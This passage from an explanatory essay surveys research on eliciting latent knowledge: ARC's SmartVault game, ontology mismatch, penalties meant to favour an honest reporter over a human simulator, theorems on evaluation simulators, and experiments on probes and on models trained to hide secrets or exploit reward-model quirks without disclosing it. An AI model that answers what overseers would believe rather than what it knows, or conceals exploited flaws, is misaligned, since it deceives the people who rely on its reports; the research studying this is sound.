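An agent could instead have a model with several levels, as people do. An engineer thinks about wings when working on aerodynamics and about atoms when working on chemistry, and knows that wings consist of atoms. A goal could keep referring to the high-level concept "diamond" while the agent's model of the underlying physics changed. When the entry was written, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with such models, even with infinite computing power, which makes this a conceptual gap by the standard of the chess example.

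Translation can also raise new questions. An agent that learns about neutrons may have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether we should care about chimpanzees as we care about people, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of those parts. ARC's rules for counterexamples exclude such borderline cases.

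In comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano objected that the puzzle might be an artefact of the diamond example, because people are inclined to define a diamond by hand. He argued that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could presumably do so again under a new physics. He still thought that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but found this a strange way to describe it. The objection doesn't apply to ARC's report, in which the builder never defines a diamond and tries to teach the reporter from examples.

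### From better labels to a model without diamonds

The builder's first proposal failed because the labels recorded only what people could tell from the video. So the builder next asks a person to operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer who happens to check 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would now get this case wrong, while the direct translator would get it right.

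The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor can detect the trick. It still fails if the AI exploits something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

The builder can try to extend human knowledge with AI assistants that do science, but this proposal failed in ARC's game because of its cost. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model might cost much more to train. The builder's next proposal is meant to avoid that expense.

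One proposal is to use gradient descent to search for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people predict the video best. People then adopt the improved net and use it to label the hard cases. The builder hopes that the search will add a better account of transistors and leave the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged.

But the search selects only for prediction, and the net that predicts best may have no "diamond" or "robber" variable. It might also keep those variables but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have an excellent model of the vault but could use it to label only the video. They couldn't tell whether the diamond is in the room, even though the builder has granted them all the knowledge there is.

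### Three kinds of mismatch

The mismatch is easiest to picture when the model works at a lower level than people do. People might think of solid objects where the model represents atoms, or of particles where it represents vibrating strings. *Alignment as Translation* describes an extreme case, in which software models the physical world perfectly, down to the smallest detail. It could predict the air vibrations when somebody says "cat" without connecting them to the cells that make up a cat. The software would need no notion of a tree or a human, so someone would still have to translate what people want into its terms.

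A commenter on that essay asked why an advanced AI would work at such a low level, when people use many levels at once. The reply was that higher-level concepts make translation easier only if they resemble ours. Christiano and colleagues doubt that a deep physical mismatch is likely, and add that it might be among the easier kinds to solve, because scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones.

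A model might instead forecast a society at a higher level, using principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person wants or believes. It would also predict quite well what individuals say, so we could easily mistake those predictions for information about what is true of those people.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, where the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts at all. The model might mix rules of thumb about how to think with beliefs about the world, or it might rely on a web of correlations with no levels. The researchers admit they can't describe this well, and they consider it plausible that models mostly think in familiar terms. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, similarly argues that "ontology identification"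 covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods.

### A world with three rules

To show that the problem doesn't depend on vague talk of diamonds, Christiano and colleagues work through a case in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, and three rules give the next step:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
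2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The predictor has learned these rules. It keeps a list of possible histories of the whole grid, with a probability for each. When an observation comes in, it discards the histories that don't fit, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and uses them to forecast what comes next.

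The people in this world can't see cells. They see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and from the way these totals change they have come to believe in seven types of object:

| Object | Live cells | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
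| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

These objects correspond to exact patterns of cells. B, for example, is a row of three live cells. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while each end cell has only one and dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, and one step later it is a row again. "Active" and "Stable" are catch-all names for whatever people find confusing.

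Now someone asks how likely it is that there is a B at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern for B, checks each of the predictor's possible histories for that pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator works out which totals people would see in each history and what they would infer from them, then reports how strongly they would believe there is a B, averaged over the histories.

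Suppose the total in one block stays at seven. People might suspect that the block contains an A and a B, since four and three make seven. But the predictor may have inferred from earlier totals and the three rules that the cells form a single motionless shape, which Life enthusiasts call a loaf. The direct translator would then answer that there is no B, while the human simulator would answer that there may be one.

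### Why the honest answer can cost more

For objects of three or four cells, the direct translator is short and quick. Its length depends on the patterns it stores, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as much space. The human simulator stores people's beliefs about how objects behave, which grow much more slowly with object size. For example, "moves diagonally" is the same length for an object of a million cells as for one of five. With large enough objects, the direct translator therefore becomes the longer program.

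Finding objects in the grid can also become slower than checking whether people's observations fit their beliefs. Finding an object requires comparing every cell in its pattern with the grid, so the work grows in proportion to the object's size. Christiano and colleagues assume that people who think in terms of larger objects also observe them more coarsely, as we do when we see a chair without seeing its atoms. The work of checking observations against beliefs then grows more slowly than the number of cells.

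This argument is about what could happen, and it depends on patterns that have no short description. A real diamond is a fairly easy case because its atoms repeat in a lattice that a short rule can specify, whereas a robber has no such lattice. The translation could even be longer than the laws the predictor uses, which take three lines here, although a good predictor also needs information about which starting arrangements are likely. A training method that favours short or fast reporters could therefore favour the wrong one. Other penalties need to be examined separately.

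### What the builder still lacks

The sorting test ignores practical limits such as length and speed. Suppose the breaker therefore grants the builder the three rules, every possible history and as much computing power as the builder wants. The builder still lacks a list matching each object to its pattern of cells. Christiano and colleagues could supply this list because they invented the world, but the people living in it could not.

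They could look for it by running the rules on every small arrangement of cells and keeping those that behave as the familiar objects do. This finds the row of three for B. For A it finds two candidates, a two-by-two square of live cells and a ring of four around an empty centre, because neither ever changes. The square is much more common, so it would probably fit the frequencies in the table better. Whether the ring is also an A is the carbon-14 question again, and the builder may leave it aside.

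The breaker can give a better reply by proposing a different list, on which a B is present wherever the totals would lead people to infer one. This list also defines a B in terms of cells, because the totals are sums over cells, and it fits everything people have seen. The builder could reject it by insisting that an object must be a fixed arrangement of cells in one place. That works in this world only because we already know what its objects are like. Nobody has a corresponding requirement for robbers, or for a predictor whose variables are nothing like cells.

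Christiano and colleagues can describe the requirement only roughly. They suggest that the predictor forecasts well because its variables correspond somehow to reality, as our own concepts do, so a translation should go from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to our concepts. They concede that they can't state precisely what such a translation should do, or even why one should exist. In the Game of Life, we can recognise the right translation, but for an arbitrary predictor the builder has no procedure for finding it and no test for a proposed one. Ontology identification may therefore be a conceptual problem.

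### Would the right match be obvious?

Perhaps people could recognize the correct interpretation of a model without a test. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, a computer that can run it, and a program that turns the results into video of us walking around and talking. Discovering that code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could see how each step leads to the video, and might work out in a few years which parts of the simulation correspond to people and chairs. Once we found the correct interpretation, everything might "click into place".

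This reply is serious because a match has to fit a great many facts, and a wrong one should soon produce nonsense, as a wrong key to a long coded message does. The reply is most convincing when the model describes the world at a lower level than we do, because we can then see how small parts make up large ones.

The idea that people will recognize the right match between a model's internals and human concepts is less convincing when a wrong match can fit the facts equally well. The human simulator gives exactly the answers that make sense to people, so they would notice no nonsense. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern about interpretability. In the hard cases, a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, and an interpretation with that much freedom can easily invent the structure that researchers hope to find. Christiano and colleagues therefore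 don't want to rely on people recognizing the right match.

The reply also assumes that something in the model matches our concept. *Natural Latents* (2025) studies what would guarantee such a match between agents with different concepts, and how far real models share our concepts is partly a question for experiments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem and assumes that the developers and the AI agree on the variables. It asks what an honest answer would mean without that assumption, if a variable corresponded to nothing in the AI's model of the world. If "robber" were such a variable, the owner of the SmartVault could read the whole predictor and ask a clear question, and nobody could yet say how an honest reporter should answer.

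## Can any training method select the honest translation?

The builder may be able to select the direct translator without recognising the right match between a predictor's variables and human concepts. Training could reward any measurable property that the direct translator has and the human simulator lacks. The two reporters give the same answers in training, so Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that depends on how a reporter computes its answers. Training then minimises the reporter's errors plus the penalty, and since the errors are equal, it should find whichever reporter has the lower penalty. They try five penalties and describe a counterexample to each, though they trust some counterexamples much less than others.

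### Penalties on a reporter's structure

The simplest idea is to penalise the reporter's complexity. The human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. If the builder trains a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are, the direct translator needs only a few of those rules. But it can still be the longer program, as in the Game of Life example. The rule for counting the people in a room, for instance, gets longer as the predictor goes from modelling solid bodies to modelling molecules, then atoms, then fields.

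Penalising computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer each question, but the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Lookup may be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but the time saved by reusing the predictor's work might grow with the predictor. The breaker replies that the training questions may be easy enough for the human simulator to answer quickly too. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since some, such as those that require decrypting a message, would be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues think this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, because someone might design a set of questions for which honest lookup is reliably faster.

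The two reporters also differ in how soon they can answer. The human simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for both its own computation and all the computation behind what it reads. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator must wait until the predictor has computed the rip.

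The breaker changes the order of events so that a very competent robber first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet settled whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter can answer that the diamond is safe as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so, which means it finishes before the honest reporter.

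Another approach uses the fact that a direct translator works only with the predictor it translates. It might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and it would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the predictor. The human simulator would work with any predictor that represents the video in the same way, so the builder penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. The breaker responds with a human simulator that stores a description of the intended predictor, checks a few variables against it before each answer, and outputs nonsense if they don't match. This reporter works with exactly one predictor. The description takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe, as a model with a few physical laws and a vast number of atoms might be. Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as completely settled, because a predictor of the real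 world also needs a complicated description of the world's starting state, including the people in it.

### An action whose significance people miss

The last penalty compares a reporter's answers across many inputs. The human simulator produces the most convincing story for each input separately, so its stories may be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault prevents it. Over some range of inputs, the system stops the robber 1% of the time and tampers with the camera 1% of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2% of cases. Some action sequences have a feature X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt neighbouring memory and then the camera, so it gives a 49% chance of tampering when X is present. People can notice X but don't know that it matters, so they still put the chance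 at 1%. When X is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while people give it 2%.

In 10,000 cases with X, the direct translator reports tampering in about 4,900 and a safe diamond in about 100. It treats the two events as independent, so it reports both in about 49 cases.

The human simulator starts from the predictor's video, in which the diamond looks safe in about 5,000 cases. A person watching would consider the two possible explanations, tampering and a successful defence, equally likely because each had a 1% chance beforehand. So the human simulator reports about 2,500 cases of each. It hardly ever reports both at once, because either one is enough to explain the video. In the human model, both happen in 0.01% of all cases (1% of 1%), which is about 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, or 25 out of 5,000.

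| In 10,000 cases with X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 4,900 | 2,500 |
| Diamond really safe | 100 | 2,500 |
| Both, if the two were independent | 49 | 625 |
| Both, as reported | 49 | 25 |

(Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% as the human simulator's chance of both, which seems to be the share of safe-looking cases. The share of all cases is half that.)

The human simulator's answers therefore contain a strong negative correlation that the direct translator's lack. In a real vault the two events might not be independent, since the system may have the resources for only one of them. But the human simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. If they overestimate it, the correlation is distorted in the opposite direction. The builder can run the reporter on many inputs to find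 out whether people underestimate or overestimate, then penalise the expected distortion.

A bad reporter can get around this by correcting its answers. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for combinations of events likely to show a telltale correlation, and adjusts the answers to push the correlation the other way without changing what the camera shows. It could even look more consistent than the direct translator. To do this, it has to know where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor several times. But a model of intermediate size might be enough. If the human network has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² times as many, a model with 2N variables could expose some of the human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency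 check might still favour honesty.

Most of these counterexamples depend on the predictor being so much bigger than the human model that anything involving only the human model takes little computation by comparison. Nobody has shown that real predictors are like this. If they are, more computing power for training won't help, because the penalty would select the reporter that uses less computation, which would be the wrong one. The failure would therefore count as conceptual under the sorting test.

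Christiano and colleagues were probably most excited about selecting a reporter based on why its answers are consistent, which would make fuller use of perfect access. The direct translator and the human simulator both give consistent answers, but for different reasons. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. The direct translator's answers might fit this expectation because the predictor has a neuron for each of those two facts and a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit it because the reporter searches for stories that people would find consistent. If the builder could state why a reporter was consistent, training could select for the right reason. But Christiano and colleagues had no good definition of a "reason" in this sense, and better tools could not measure it without one.

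### What the contest added

The Alignment Research Center's prize contest in early 2022 produced many more proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the entries into families and gives counterexamples to each family, including the ones that won prizes.

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. True answers should help, but a bad reporter can also hide information in its answers to questions that nobody can check. In an extreme case, it could encode the predictor's activations in claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

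Sam Marks proposed penalising abrupt changes in the answers. For example, a robber might take one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then halve the time on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up entirely between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly identical, so the direct translator answers almost the same way about both, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting a safe diamond. However, a small change in the world is difficult to define. A predictor might store what it has inferred as sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes what the sentence means.

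Several winners suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, so that an honest reporter would need only a small update each time. Machine-learning researchers commonly hold a similar view, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The counterexample is a predictor that starts using a completely new way of forecasting alongside the old one. Translating the new part honestly would require a large addition to the reporter, while simulating a human's answers might require a smaller one. The reporter's honesty could then depend on how the predictor happens to store the relevant facts.

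In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues at ARC were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano also gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their whole picture. These forecasts are too loose to score exactly, but the optimistic one doesn't seem to have come true. After the contest, Xu reported neither a simple trick nor a core obstruction, and in June 2026 *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still described the field as lacking a precise formal framework for the problem. The major progress doesn't seem to have happened either, but since Christiano gave it a 25% chance, that is only weak evidence against his forecasting.

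### A theorem about training on feedback

Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward, Paul Rapoport, Tom Everitt and Jon Richens tried to supply that framework. They proved a version of Christiano and colleagues' informal claim that good feedback on a reporter's answers doesn't guarantee honesty.

They describe training with causal influence diagrams. These resemble the Bayes nets of ARC's game but have three kinds of variable: chance variables for facts about the world, decision variables for what the agent does, and utility variables for what training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides.

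Suppose an AI answers questions about the weather using a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine, Y, isn't in the report, but it influences these measurements, so the diagram has arrows from Y to them and the AI can use them to guess Y. The developers can't observe sunshine either, so their reward can't depend on it directly and the diagram has no arrow from Y to the utility. Y is then called latent for the developers.

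To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for how the world really works and one for how the agent represents it. (They leave open what in a network would count as a belief.) Suppose someone asks about Y and the agent answers y. The answer is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model A, given what the agent has observed:

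Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | observations), for every possible value y′.

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes honestly make a wrong call, and one who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes may honestly overrule a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to get honest ones, as long as somebody can tell which answers are true.

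Friedl and colleagues' main example is an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training data, and every label is right. The developers then want to use the agent on code with subtle failures that the engineer would miss. The agent could have learned to predict whether code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both policies score perfectly in training, but they give different answers about the code with subtle failures. They call an agent that has learned to predict the evaluator's verdict an evaluation simulator, a more general version of ARC's human simulator.

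Theorem 5.1 shows that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and so dishonest. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses a policy with the highest expected reward whenever the circumstances shift. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. An engineer who always overlooks the same kind of bug makes learnable mistakes, but unpredictable slips don't count.

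Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward function for true answers with one for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same policies are best under both. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator is therefore robustly capable in training, so the strategy may produce it.

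A strategy is "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that definition, Theorem 5.2 is more an exact statement of the first round of ARC's game than a new obstacle. It rules out certainty that training will produce an honest agent, but it doesn't give a probability, so it would still hold if training produced an honest agent 99 times in 100.

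The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that select on a model's internals. A penalty on computing time, like ARC's other structural penalties, can favour one of two reporters even if they give identical answers. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest interpretability as a source of feedback. But selecting on internals isn't enough to get the honest reporter, since a strategy can also prefer the wrong one, as happens in ARC's counterexamples.

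Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Their result therefore shows that feedback can fail even without an ontology mismatch. The assumption also makes perfect access more useful, because a builder who knew where the agent's version of Y was could calculate its most probable value and check the agent's answer against it. But the builder may not know which activations represent Y, since the assumption guarantees only that the agent has such a variable.

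### Probes on models with planted errors

The theorem concerns what training could produce, so experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary models go wrong. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a model's knowledge without labels. It presents each question twice, once with "yes" attached and once with "no". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to about one but aren't both near 50%. Information about what is true should have this property.

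Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, compared this method with probes that use labels. They trained 96 models, eight on each of 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so with "Bob" in the prompt, 24 + 31 = 65 counts as true and 24 + 31 = 55 as false.

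The best probe trained only on Alice's questions recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's. In a harder test, with probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's, the best one recovered 75%. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% in this test, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, as its inventors intended. A separate method, which flags unusual patterns in the activations without any examples of wrong answers, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where chance is 0.5.

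This is good evidence that a model can retain the right answer in a form that a simple probe can read, even when training has taught it to output a wrong one. But people already know the answers to these questions, so a probe that tracks the truth would get the same score as one that tracks what well-informed people believe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements generalise well to logical variations and question answering, but it describes them as probably capturing an overlap of accepted human belief and objective fact.

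There may also be no single representation of truth for a probe to find. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on one task generally failed on others. This may depend partly on which layers researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that were nearly perfect on simple statements from the fourth layer of a model onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Testing these probes only on statements without "not" would not have revealed the problem. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

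*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual test sets are too easy and introduces harder ones. In some, another feature is more prominent than truth. For example, one set pairs a right and a wrong solution to each maths problem and has a character in the prompt agree with one of them at random. In others, nearly all the training examples are of one kind, as when 99% of a set of computer commands are safe. Another set mixes maths with political claims that have no agreed answer, to test whether a method is suitably unsure about the politics.

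No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Most methods sorted statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when the prompt was about accuracy. Combining several probes, or mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped only partly. These failures happened in ordinary models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on features that people can easily name, so they don't require an alien ontology or a predictor of unlimited size.

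### Models trained to conceal what they know

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and a third gave advice that fitted the user's gender. A second AI then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Reading the model's internals consistently helped, but the best techniques in every setting used only its inputs and outputs. The second AI knew what sort of secret to look for, such as a word or a gender, which an auditor of a real model might not.

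In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) built something closer to ARC's reporter. They add a small set of weights to a model and switch them on only after the model has finished its response, so that it can review what it wrote. They tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to exploit made-up preferences of a reward model, such as one for country populations in brackets, and never to disclose it. The model reported none of the affected responses without the added weights, but with them it flagged 96.6% and correctly passed 95.3% of the clean ones. Many of the reviews described the specific made-up preference, which an outside reader could not have known about.

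Dietz and colleagues tried to avoid training a human simulator. If someone who saw only the responses could have written the training reviews, imitating that person would be the easiest thing for the model to learn. So they told the AI that wrote the reviews which responses came from a prompt designed to cause misbehaviour. This is much like ARC's proposal to have the vault's operator label the data, and it has the same weakness, since the model could learn to imitate the better-informed reviewer and still fail on anything that reviewer would miss.

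They also estimated how much of the accuracy came from surface cues. An unmodified model that read the same responses flagged 46.1% of the affected ones, so cues in the text evidently matter a lot. In a separate test on a smaller model, Gemma, they swapped the prompts attached to the responses. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma reviewed its own responses, and by 4.5 points when it reviewed a different model's, where it had no hidden reasoning of its own to draw on. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to latent knowledge. The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that the reviews depended on surface cues about as much as on anything internal.

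*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) tests a way to change how a model generalises from flawed feedback. The method does not use the model's internals. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, prompts describe an evaluator without them. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right, and training partly rewarded it for agreeing with the user. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers. With the descriptions, it accepted 21.6% on average, although three of the nine runs did not improve.

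In their other experiment, they trained a model only on politically slanted articles. Labeling each article with its slant during training, then giving the model the label "unbiased" in use, raised its score for even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The same model scored 82.0% without any of this training, so the method undid only part of the damage from the slanted data.

Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest had proposed a similar idea, which was to train a reporter on the judgments of better and better evaluators and then extrapolate to a perfect one. ARC replied that if each example carries a label for the quality of its evaluator, the simplest thing to learn may be how the training data depend on that label. The reporter's behavior is then unpredictable when it is given a label that no real evaluator could have earned. The addition experiment extrapolated a short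 way, from evaluators who were somewhat easy to sway to one who couldn't be swayed at all, and anyone could check the sums.

Nearly all of this work uses questions whose correct answers the researchers know, and this is hard to avoid. Mallen and colleagues say it isn't practical to run experiments in areas where human experts struggle, because they would have no correct answers to measure progress against. The experiments make it more plausible that honest reporting will be easy to get from many ordinary models, but ARC's worst case is a model that knows things nobody can check, and for which honest translation is more demanding than imitating a person. A reporter that always agreed with whoever wrote the answer key would get a perfect score in these experiments, no matter how it answered questions for which nobody could write a key.

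## Could a model think in concepts that have no human equivalent?

How much an ontology mismatch matters depends on how far the model's concepts differ from ours. The builder's job would be much easier if the SmartVault's predictor had one variable for diamonds and another for robbers than if it had no such variables. The likely size of the difference is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. It also matters whether people could learn the concepts they lack.

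### Why different minds might share concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away from it, and the few that do are worth keeping track of. The position of each molecule in a kettle hardly matters to someone across the room, but the water's temperature does. If the hypothesis is right, very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts, including a good share of the ones humans use.

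In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell prove a result that supports part of this. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Two agents, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. She can be sure if Λ meets two conditions:

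- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ says nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation is enough by itself to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, X₁ provides almost no further information about X₂.

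Bob's variable must carry all the information that the two chunks share. That includes the temperature, because either chunk reveals it, so Bob's variable must determine the temperature. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially accounts for the connection between them. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

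Both results still hold approximately when the conditions do. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same majority, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

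This answers the worry that two equally good predictors might have nothing in common inside, but only for concepts that are natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that a set of observations may have none. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's variable is the position and speed of every molecule in a chunk, it determines the temperature, but someone who could read all those numbers would still have to know what to calculate from them.

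The redundancy condition causes more trouble in the SmartVault. If X₁ and X₂ are footage from two cameras, any concept that meets the condition is a function of the footage, so it has the same value for a real diamond and for a perfect fake image of one. The concept could therefore be "something that looks like a diamond" but not "diamond". The approximate version doesn't help much, because it allows a small average error and tampering may be rare enough to fall within that error. The guarantee could cover the diamond itself if the observations were parts of the world, such as two pieces of the crystal. But then the owner and the predictor would have to make the same predictions about those parts, and they disagree most when the predictor knows something the owner doesn't.

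Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why trained systems might use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between the observations, so limited capacity would push a system toward using it. They expect this but haven't proved it.

### Do neural networks converge?

*Natural Latents* cites a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as evidence that concepts converge. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, they approach a single shared representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They named the idea after Plato's theory that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

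In their main test, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each pair of picture and caption, the test finds the ten pairs with the most similar pictures and the ten with the most similar captions, judging by these numbers, then counts how many pairs are in both groups. They found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

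Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. With the original 1,024 items, one pair of models scored 0.135, so between one and two of the ten neighbours matched on average. When the models could choose neighbours from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but less than one match in a hundred. Pairs of models that both worked on pictures did not show this drop.

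The likely reason is that a small collection offers few alternatives. If it contains only a few vehicles, both models will place a photograph of a car near them. With millions of pictures, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, and both are sensible matches. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the agreement held steady. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that the upward trend levels off for recent language models.

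Part of the original trend may also have come from the way researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the representations are unrelated. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in measures of overall structure then largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match.

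You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour test covers small regions and ignores distances, whereas the overall measures cover everything and depend on distances or similar quantities. So they built an overall test that ignores distances. It links all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models have in common. This agreement also remained after the correction and generally rose with the models' ability. It weakened as they required the lengths of the links to match more closely.

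So the models' representations match to some extent on which things are related, but much less on how closely. In their survey, Barez and colleagues similarly find more support for the claim that networks learn similar algorithms than for the claim that their representations converge. None of this measures how far a model's concepts are from a person's. The models' representations may also match partly because the models learned from similar material, pictures people took and text people wrote.

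### Chess concepts that grandmasters lacked

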